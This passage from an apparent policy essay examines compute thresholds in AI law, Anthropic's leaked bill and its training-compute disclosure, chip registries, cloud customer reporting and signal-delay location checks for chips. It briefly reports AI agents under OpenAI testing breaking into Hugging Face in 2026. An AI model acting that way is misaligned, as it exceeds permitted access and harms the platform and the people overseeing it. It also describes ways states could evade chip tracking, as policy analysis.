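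Better information would not remove the whole discrepancy, because Epoch AI leaves synthetic data generation out of its totals. Even an accurate Epoch AI figure for a model could therefore be lower than the one the developer must report to the Commission.

### A total that depends on conventions

The operations in a training run are real, but their total depends on decisions to include discarded samples, exclude discarded experiments and leave out recomputation. The volume of real trees in the Saxon foresters' tables similarly depended on the size classes and standard trees they had chosen.

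Research linking compute to performance also involves choices about what to count. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in scaling laws is best understood as "logical compute", an abstraction that omits many details of how the hardware carries out the computation. This supports leaving out recomputation, since the aim is to predict what a model can do, not how heavily the chips were used. It is less useful for deciding how to count distillation or synthetic data, where the relevant computation may have happened in another model.

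Two governments that adopted the same threshold of 10^25 could therefore regulate different models if their counting rules differed. The counting rules are also easier to change than the number. The Commission must adopt a delegated act, a formal piece of secondary legislation, to amend the threshold. But it lists the excluded work in non-binding guidelines, where it says the list may change as technology evolves. The Commission could bring many more models above the threshold by removing distillation from that list, without changing the number in the law.

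## Setting the number and what follows from crossing it

Once officials can calculate a model's total compute, they have to choose the threshold at which a rule applies and what happens to a developer who crosses it. They should settle the consequence first, because a threshold that is good enough to trigger an inspection may be much too crude for a ban.

### Triggers and caps

Crossing the European or Californian threshold triggers duties, while a cap forbids training above it. Both kinds of rule can apply to a harmless model (a false alarm) or fail to apply to a dangerous one (a miss), but false alarms are far more serious under a cap.

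Suppose a dangerous model would do harm worth H, acting against a harmless one would waste C, and p is the chance that a model just over the line is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is $10 billion and tests cost $2 million, testing is worthwhile once p exceeds about 1 in 5,000. Forbidding a model that would have been worth $1 billion is worthwhile only if p exceeds 1 in 11. The dollar figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that tests prevent the harm as reliably as a ban does. If tests caught only half of the dangerous models, the minimum p for testing would rise to about 1 in 2,500, still far below the minimum for a ban.

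The answer changes if the harm is human extinction. Someone who put that loss at only $10 trillion would accept the $1 billion ban at odds of 1 in 10,000, and would not tolerate tests that miss half of the dangerous models. Much of the disagreement about caps is therefore about the size of the harm, H, and the quality of the tests, so counting operations more accurately will not settle it.

A cap also makes its own errors harder to find. A regulator that tests a model and finds it harmless can relax the rule, but if the cap prevents the model from being built, nobody can check whether the ban was necessary.

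The most detailed proposal for a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. It also sets a lower trigger of 10^22, above which governments must report runs to an international technical body before they start, and the body monitors them. The body can allow larger runs, under supervision, in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions would reduce the harm from false alarms, but they would require officials to judge what a model is for, which a compute cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

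A cap can limit something other than compute. In November 2026 a California state report recommended independent testing at every stage of development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Officials would still need a way to tell when a developer had reached the cap.

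### The numbers in force and proposed

The table lists the main compute thresholds and their legal effects. It includes a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The bill would have classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems.

| Rule | Line, in operations | What follows from crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
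| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The developer had to report its training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
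| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | The same reports | The same |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | The model would count as a frontier system | Leaked October 2026; not enacted |
| MIRI's draft treaty, monitored band | 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report and international monitoring | Proposal, November 2025 |
| MIRI's draft treaty, prohibited band | Above 10^24, or above 10^23 in post-training | Ban, with possible exceptions | The same |

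New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

MIRI's cap is a tenth of the European trigger and a hundredth of the Californian one. By the simple formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much compute as the treaty would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that anyone can download, used about three times the cap. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would fall in the monitored band. The treaty would therefore prohibit training runs of a size that several companies had already completed when MIRI published it.

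Developers can contest the European threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it if the model's abilities or reach justify doing so. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's power, so in California a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model.

### How officials arrive at a number

Policymakers usually start from the largest existing model when they set a compute threshold. When the EU's negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold in President Biden's order was ten times higher, above every model then publicly known, so it would apply only to the next generation. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same 10^26 in 2024, and SB 53 kept it. By then the number was familiar, which gave legislators a reason to choose it but didn't show that models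 above it were dangerous.

An anchor of this kind soon becomes outdated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models grows tenfold in about a year and a half. A threshold that covers only the two leading companies when legislators draft it may cover a dozen by the time it takes effect.

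Legislators can instead start from cost and choose a number that only well-funded developers can reach. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of its peak speed needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, close to the $100 million in SB 1047's cost condition. A run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million, and one of 10^24 costs $1.4 million. These sums exclude staff and experiments, but they are a rough guide to who is affected. For example, a start-up with good investors could pay for a run of 10^25 operations, but a university department could not.

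Neither method identifies the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. To do that, officials would need to know how much compute it takes for a particular ability to appear, and researchers have mostly learned this only after the ability has appeared. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's early GPT-3 models, where performance was close to zero in the smaller models and rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Nobody has a comparable curve for how well models can help a novice make a pathogen.

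The order tried to account for danger by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but at least one model had already passed it. Epoch AI later estimated that xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model announced a few months before the order, had used about six times that much compute. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 is also based on a judgement about danger, and it is set well below the frontier in case researchers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. The size of that margin is a guess, but anyone proposing a cap has to guess, because waiting for a catastrophe to provide the evidence would defeat the cap's purpose.

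### False alarms and misses

Lowering the threshold to miss fewer dangerous models also means it covers more harmless ones. No threshold avoids both problems, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found.

The best forecast of how many models each threshold will catch is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected how much compute the world would spend on training each year and divided it among runs of different sizes. Their 90 percent range for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore exempt only about half of them. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before, so a regulator that can cope in 2026 may have a backlog in 2028.

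A relative threshold would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a relative threshold rises with the frontier whether or not older models have become safe. A model that could help make a weapon in 2026 would drop out of the rule by 2028 without having changed. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run.

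Actual counts were some way behind the pace the forecast implies. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, with about two arriving each month during 2024. Reaching the forecast's median of 165 by the end of 2028 would take more than three a month from mid-2025 on. That is plausible if growth continues, but counts for 2026 are a weak test of the forecast because they depend on outside estimates of undisclosed compute totals. The problem is worse at 10^26 than at 10^25. If analysts estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for a model that used 8 × 10^25, they would wrongly include it in the count above 10^26, though it would still belong in the count above 10^25.

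A well-placed compute threshold can also fail because of another condition in the same law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California said the episode did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the four kinds of reportable incident in SB 53 involve actual death, injury or catastrophe, so a model trained with far more than 10^26 operations can do something alarming without creating a duty to report it.

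### The dispute over Anthropic's bill

These problems became a public argument in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential copy of Anthropic's draft bill. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected to the 10^25 line on 17 October. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

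AI safety advocates thought the draft was too lenient. Crossing the 10^25 threshold would not have been enough to block a model. The government could have blocked one only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports. Critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Sacks thought the 10^25 threshold was too low, while the safety advocates thought the harm threshold was too high. Both could be right, since only the harm threshold would have determined whether the government could block a model.

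Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected this defence, arguing that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it. This is a fair point about numbers in particular, given how long 10^26 has stayed in American drafts.

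Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. This time Sacks compared the proposed threshold with the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, about a hundred times as many. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports his argument that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

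The second argument is strong. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million, they would add 14 percent to the cost of a $14 million run at 10^25, but only 0.14 percent to the cost of a run at 10^27. A bill could address this without moving the compute threshold, by lightening the duties for small firms or adding a revenue condition.

The figure of 10^27 was a reasonable guess. Outsiders estimated that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. With training compute growing fourfold each year, the largest models would have reached 10^27 by January 2026.

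### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same on X and clarified that the totals included post-training.

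For these models, the gap was less than tenfold, rather than the hundredfold that Sacks described. Anthropic chose what to reveal, and the disclosure helped its side of the argument, but it still weakens the case for the higher threshold. A law that uses 10^26 to identify frontier models is failing at its main task, because that threshold misses most of the year's models from one of the leading developers, including some of the most capable in the world when they came out.

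The immediate effect in California is smaller than this suggests. Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the line, and it publishes long safety documents for its models anyway. But the law requires transparency reports only for models above the line. A more secretive developer with equally efficient methods could release a model as capable as some of these Claude models and publish nothing.

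The disclosure also shows how little outsiders knew about the totals, which analysts had to infer from prices, chip purchases and test scores. Kaplan's remark is consistent with the pattern that score-based estimates tend to be too high for efficient developers. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov reconsidered this estimate and worked through what a total four times lower would imply about chip use, model size and number format. Several combinations of these could produce the same public facts.

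SB 53 does little to fix this, since the transparency reports it requires don't have to include a model's training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must record training compute in technical documentation that the Commission can demand. The Commission can therefore check whether a model is above the Act's threshold, but the public cannot.

### What the disclosure leaves open

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. "Most" could exclude its largest models, since the company also releases small, cheap ones. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the biggest, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. Sacks's figure could still be right for one of those, or for another company's best model.

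The totals also depend on what Anthropic counted besides post-training, for example whether it included generating synthetic data, as the Commission does. A regulator could not use the December statement to decide whether any particular Claude model crosses a threshold.

The consequences for a treaty are harder to judge. backslashN called the news bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because dangerous training might soon fit into clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded only that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

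That is a hundred times MIRI's cap, so if Nesov's guess is right, anyone who obeyed the ban still could not build such a model. A frontier model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be only thirty times over the cap, and Anthropic has said that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Without the total for each model, a government negotiating the treaty could not tell how large the margin was.

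## Registering chips, reporting cloud customers and verifying location

A regulator can enforce a compute threshold only on developers it knows about. Outsiders misjudged even Anthropic's well-known models, and a company trying to hide would be harder to assess. Officials who taxed land solved a similar problem with cadastral surveys.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip. Many developers train on chips they rent, so cloud providers would also report who their customers are. Location verification would check that each chip is at its recorded address.

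Each measure leaves a gap that another can fill. If a data centre in Malaysia registers its chips, the register lists the operator but not the foreign developer renting them. Reports on cloud customers don't cover developers that own their chips. By verifying a chip's location, officials learn which country it is in, but not who is using it over the internet. The United States has adopted part of the customer reporting measure and may soon legislate for location verification, while chip registration is still mostly a proposal.

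### What a registry would record

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the proposal to pause frontier AI development, describes a registry entry most fully. Manufacturers would register every high-performance AI chip when they make it, and the entry would list the chip's owner, each transfer, where it is used and its declared purpose. Customs agencies would check shipments against the registry and seize undeclared chips, and certified auditors would regularly visit the laboratories and large data centres that hold the chips. The proposal acknowledges that this is a bigger job than tracking satellites, because factories make millions of these chips a year and they are easy to carry.

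The best place to start registering chips is the factory, because there are so few factories. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates a registry as feasible in the near term. Nobody is likely to evade the registry by building a secret factory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that advanced chips are too difficult to make for a secret factory to produce untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art.

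Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a data centre, and a few years later to a second-hand dealer. The same paper proposes requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report these transfers. Unreported sales would make a chip registry out of date, as they did with the old land registers. Requiring both the buyer and the seller to file would help, because a sale with only one report would stand out.

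Scrapping is another weak point. If an owner reports 500 chips as destroyed but sends them to a dealer, their entries are closed and nobody will look for them again. To prevent this, an inspector would have to watch the destruction, or collect the remains and check the serial numbers. The declared purpose is probably the least useful part of an entry, since the same chip can be used to model proteins one week and train a language model the next.

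*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a registry to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check whether the material at a site matches the records. For chips the sum would be:

missing chips = chips made − chips found − chips destroyed

The error in a chip registry has to be very small. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in a year. Suppose a registry covers 5 million such chips and accounts for 99 percent of them, which would be a good result for most government databases. The 50,000 missing chips could together perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough to exceed every compute threshold in force. Most of the gap would probably be clerical error, but officials could not tell that from the total. They would have to see whether the missing chips were spread over thousands of owners or concentrated in a few.

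### Chips already sold and chips that go missing

A registry that records chips at the factory misses every chip sold before it began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that owners declare these chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install security cameras so that declared chips could not leave unnoticed. Governments could start at once with existing technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

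Inspectors would mainly follow chips through the supply chain and search for secret data centres as a supplement. They may be unable to find a hidden site, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a search limited to very large buildings would miss more and more training. Inspectors couldn't count chips that an owner never declared, but manufacturers' sales records would show where some of those chips first went.

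Old chips would matter less and less to a rule about frontier models, because newer ones are faster and use less power for the same work. But under a low cap, chips that a frontier laboratory had long since replaced would still be worth tracking. About 80 H100s running for a year could reach the cap of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty.

Nobody has a good figure for how many chips already escape export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because analysts have to work from press reports, court cases and traders' claims. Even 10,000 chips, if all were H100s, could perform more than 10^26 operations in a year. They would not all be in one place, though, and chips spread among a thousand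 buyers pose a different problem from the same number held by one.

Individual cases suggest that large diversions are possible but do not show how common they are. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. A larger case involves Megaspeed, which reportedly had deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that some of those chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including servers, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. If 1% of them were diverted, those 3,000 chips could perform almost 4 × 10^25 operations in a year, about forty times MIRI's cap.

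These figures support a registry for a reason that has little to do with treaties. Analysts now estimate smuggling from detected cases, which are an unreliable guide to the total. With a registry, they could compare the number of chips made with the number inspectors can find.

### What a cloud provider can see

Banks have long had to identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments. Know-your-customer rules would require cloud companies to do something similar with customers who rent large numbers of chips.

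The provider already has part of the information. Heim and colleagues list the number and type of chips a customer uses, when those chips run and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. The provider needs most of this for billing. The traffic can suggest what the customer is doing, because a cluster that answers users' questions constantly exchanges data with the outside world, whereas one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby.

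A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute from the type and number of chips rented and the length of the rental. At full rated speed, 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit numbers would double that, to about half the EU's threshold of 10^25. The provider can therefore establish that many customers are below the threshold without looking at their code or data, and without knowing the utilisation rate that makes an exact count difficult.

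A customer above the ceiling is harder to judge, because the provider cannot see which model is running, what data it is training on or what it can do. The chips may also run several jobs in a month. Reinforcement learning makes the traffic test less reliable, since the model produces large amounts of text during training but sends little of it outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements such as power consumption could identify a workload if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it. They think temporary access to the customer's code would help, but many customers would consider that much more intrusive than billing.

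Someone can also rent a large amount of compute in small pieces from unrelated providers. Each provider would see an ordinary customer, and only an authority that received all the reports could add them up. That is a good reason to send the reports to one place, but critics of surveillance worry about an authority being able to combine them.

### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. An order Donald Trump signed in January 2021 called for the identity checks, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training. Biden left office before the department finished the rule, and Trump then revoked the 2023 order, including its instruction to collect the AI reports.

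The department returned to cloud computing through American export controls, which apply when somebody sends a controlled product or technology abroad. In 2009 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. A company that could not legally receive advanced American chips in China could therefore rent them in a third country. The law firm Wiley gives this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

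A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It restricts the chips that go into the data centre, and still does not treat renting compute as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is the most important of these countries.

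"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would perform 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU's compute threshold, although BIS set its number for a different purpose.

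The rule counts computing power across data centres that work as one network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting its chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that bought its chips for European customers may need a licence to move them within the country if it starts serving Chinese customers. Data centres that already provide this much compute to the listed companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

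The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. It exempts sales to American companies operating there, but the exporter must report them. These reports could supply some of the entries a registry would need.

To comply, data centres, chip factories and exporters have to find out who their customers are, including anyone in a listed country who owns or controls them indirectly. This know-your-customer duty is narrow, because it covers where the customer's parent company is but not what the customer is training. If an American laboratory rented 100,000 chips for a dangerous training run, the rule would not affect it. The abandoned 2024 proposal was closer to what a safety regulator needs, because it would have required reports about the models themselves.

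The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. Exporters have to investigate their buyers, but a customer who hides behind several shell companies may deceive even an honest exporter. The government relies on the exporter as Scott's outsider relies on a local guide, but the exporter may not know who the real buyer is either.

### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

A chip's owner can report a false address, so officials want a way to check the address without visiting. The main proposal uses the fact that nothing travels faster than light.

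A trusted computer at a known place, which engineers call a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied. The server measures how long the exchange took. Since the signal had to travel both ways:

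greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to 200 kilometres. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip and network equipment take time to respond. A cautious verifier would use 300 kilometres, since a radio link carries signals faster than fibre.

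A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves almost nothing about its location. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around the server, so using several servers narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap.

This is accurate enough for some borders but not others. A 2-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is well over 1,000 kilometres away. The same reply to a server in Taipei does not, because the Taiwan Strait is less than 200 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The verifier also needs a server within a few hundred kilometres of every lawful data centre, and must be sure nobody has moved a server or altered its measurements.

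The secret key is the main security problem. As Scher and Thiergart explain, someone who extracted it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. They cite work suggesting that chips will probably need better protection against tampering, including a 2024 study of location verification by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The method is less intrusive than an inspection because it gives only a rough location and doesn't require anyone to enter the building.

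A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a strict firewall. If 1 million chips were in the scheme and half a percent didn't reply in a given month, officials would have 5,000 cases to follow up. Location checks would therefore reduce the number of inspections but not eliminate the need for them.

### Whether Nvidia's chips can already do it

Some of the necessary technology already exists. Nvidia's H100 contains a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can run code and store data that the rest of the machine can't read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that it could be used to confirm a chip's location.

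In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips across data centres and that could indicate which country the chips are in. It helps honest owners track their equipment, but Nvidia has not explained whether it could stop smugglers, who would have good reason not to run it.

The industry's public position is more doubtful. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview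 with MIT Technology Review.

Foster's account is some evidence, though not strong, that chips can report their location. The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster wants the bill to pass. The two statements may also be about different things. Making a chip answer a server is easy, but making it do so reliably when its owner is a hostile government with a good laboratory is much harder. A law against ordinary smuggling may need only a chip that answers, whereas an AI treaty between rival states would need something close to that level of reliability.

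### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Foster and other members of both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. In June Huizenga filed a version of the act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in mid-November, and observers expected the final text in December.

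The bill would require, within a year of becoming law, that every covered chip exported to a foreign country, or moved within one, have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether it has gone somewhere forbidden. An earlier text before the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required a mechanism that permits location verification. The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lets the Commerce Department choose a periodic audit at the customer's site, a regular statement from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, a signal exchanged with a landmark server, or another method it approves. The department may also combine methods.

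A company's statement is easy to provide and probably adequate for chips that never leave an American firm's control, but it adds little when a middleman may be lying. An audit produces better evidence if the visit is a surprise. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" visits, so an owner with something to hide might have time to move it. The wording would allow the department to make unannounced visits but would not require it to.

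Rehman's other main complaint is that the bill allows too much time. The first version gave the department 180 days to require security mechanisms, but the current one gives it a year. Better mechanisms could take about four years, since the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them. If the bill became law this month, the first requirements could arrive as late as December 2027.

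Two limits in Huizenga's text matter more for an AI settlement than the deadlines. The bill doesn't direct the department to require a remote kill switch or physical changes to chips for location checks. Both limits address reasonable fears about cost and security, but without physical changes the department is left relying on software and existing hardware, which may not protect the secret key well enough against a state.

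The bill would let the department record the location and current user of each exported chip, which would be the beginning of a registry, but wouldn't require it to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it might help verify a later treaty. This seems right, since a government can't reconstruct several years of missing sales records once negotiations begin, and keeping them from the start should cost comparatively little.

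The bill also would not apply to chips inside the United States, where many of the largest AI data centres are. That exemption makes sense in a law against smuggling to China, but other governments would be unlikely to accept it in a treaty. Washington would have to open its own data centres to similar checks.

The bill's supporters offer chip owners a benefit in return. According to the original U.S. Senate text, better chip security would let the government loosen export controls and send larger shipments to partner countries more quickly. Landowners had a similar reason to tolerate the cadastral survey, because a register that helped the tax collector could also help them prove what they owned. Owners are more likely to keep their entries accurate if they gain from doing so.

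### Privacy, secrecy and control

Heim and colleagues, who support compute governance, also set out the main objections to it. More reporting gives more people access to private and commercial information, which increases the chance of leaks. Control over large amounts of compute brings economic and political power, so officials could abuse that control and companies could try to capture the regulator. An authoritarian government could use the reported information against its opponents.

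The proposals would exempt small users and computing unrelated to AI. Only direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing would have to identify themselves, so people who use a chatbot or rent a few chips would not. The checks could rely on data the provider already has, such as chip hours and how the chips are connected. The system would also need limits on what a regulator could request, protection for whistleblowers, public reports and review by the courts.

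This answers most of the personal privacy objection. A record that a company rented 20,000 chips in Ohio reveals nothing about any individual. The company's commercial secrets are harder to protect, because a competitor could use the same record to guess when its next model will be ready and how large it will be. A full register would also show a thief or a hostile state where the world's most valuable chips are. Regulators could reduce these risks by publishing only totals and keeping exact addresses in national hands, but some officials would still need the details.

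The objection about abuse of power is more serious, since a later legislature can remove the safeguards that one adds today. Officials' powers over registered chips matter as much as the information they can see in the registry. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Officials can use a location check to learn that a chip has moved, but an operating licence would let them turn it off or refuse to turn it on. A treaty that stopped large training runs might need this power, but the power would also give whoever controlled the licences enormous influence over the companies and countries that depend on the chips.

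A registry on its own meets only the first of Scott's four conditions for disaster. It becomes more dangerous when the state can also force compliance remotely and nobody is strong enough to object. This is a good reason to decide on any operating licence separately, with its own vote and safeguards, even if the same hardware could support both the registry and the licence.

### How small a harmless cluster would have to be

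Any registry needs a minimum size to exclude small systems such as gaming computers. The right minimum depends on how much compute a dangerous model requires. The table compares three proposed or existing thresholds, assuming H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Line | Size in H100s | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty: registration of clusters | 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 5 years | 50 years |
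| US remote-access rule: licence | About 760 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 5 to 6 weeks | About a year |
| Scher and Thiergart: example of registration at 1 megawatt | About 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | A month | 10 months |

If only models trained with more than 10^26 operations were dangerous, regulators could safely ignore a cluster of 1,000 H100s, because it would need eight years to train one. If the danger began at 10^25, the same cluster could train a dangerous model in about ten months. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips fits its cap of 10^24 reasonably well, since 16 chips would take five years to reach the cap and few developers would continue a run that long while chips and methods were improving. Sixteen chips could still exceed the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 in six months.

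A registry would work even less well for specialised models. Eight H100s, the usual number in a single server, could reach President Biden's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models in a year. If a model of that size could help someone make a weapon, no workable registry would catch it, and officials would have to rely on other measures, such as controls on biological data or laboratory materials.

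A single cluster is also the wrong unit to register if developers can combine several. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that clusters below a registration threshold can together exceed a training limit. The paper recommends adding memory to the definition of a cluster and supporting the registry with chip tracking, financial investigation and whistleblowers. A better definition would cover more clusters, but only chip tracking and whistleblowers would reveal that the owners of several small clusters were working together.

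These calculations concern training. Running a finished model takes far less compute, and 16 H100s are enough to run some of the large models that anyone can download. A small unregistered cluster might therefore be able to run a stolen dangerous model even if it could never train one.

The answer matters to plans for slower, internationally managed AI development. In the discussion that followed Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN described one such plan, called Plan A. The plan assumed that researchers could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. The less compute frontier models need, the sooner that assumption fails, and publishing the methods makes it fail sooner still.

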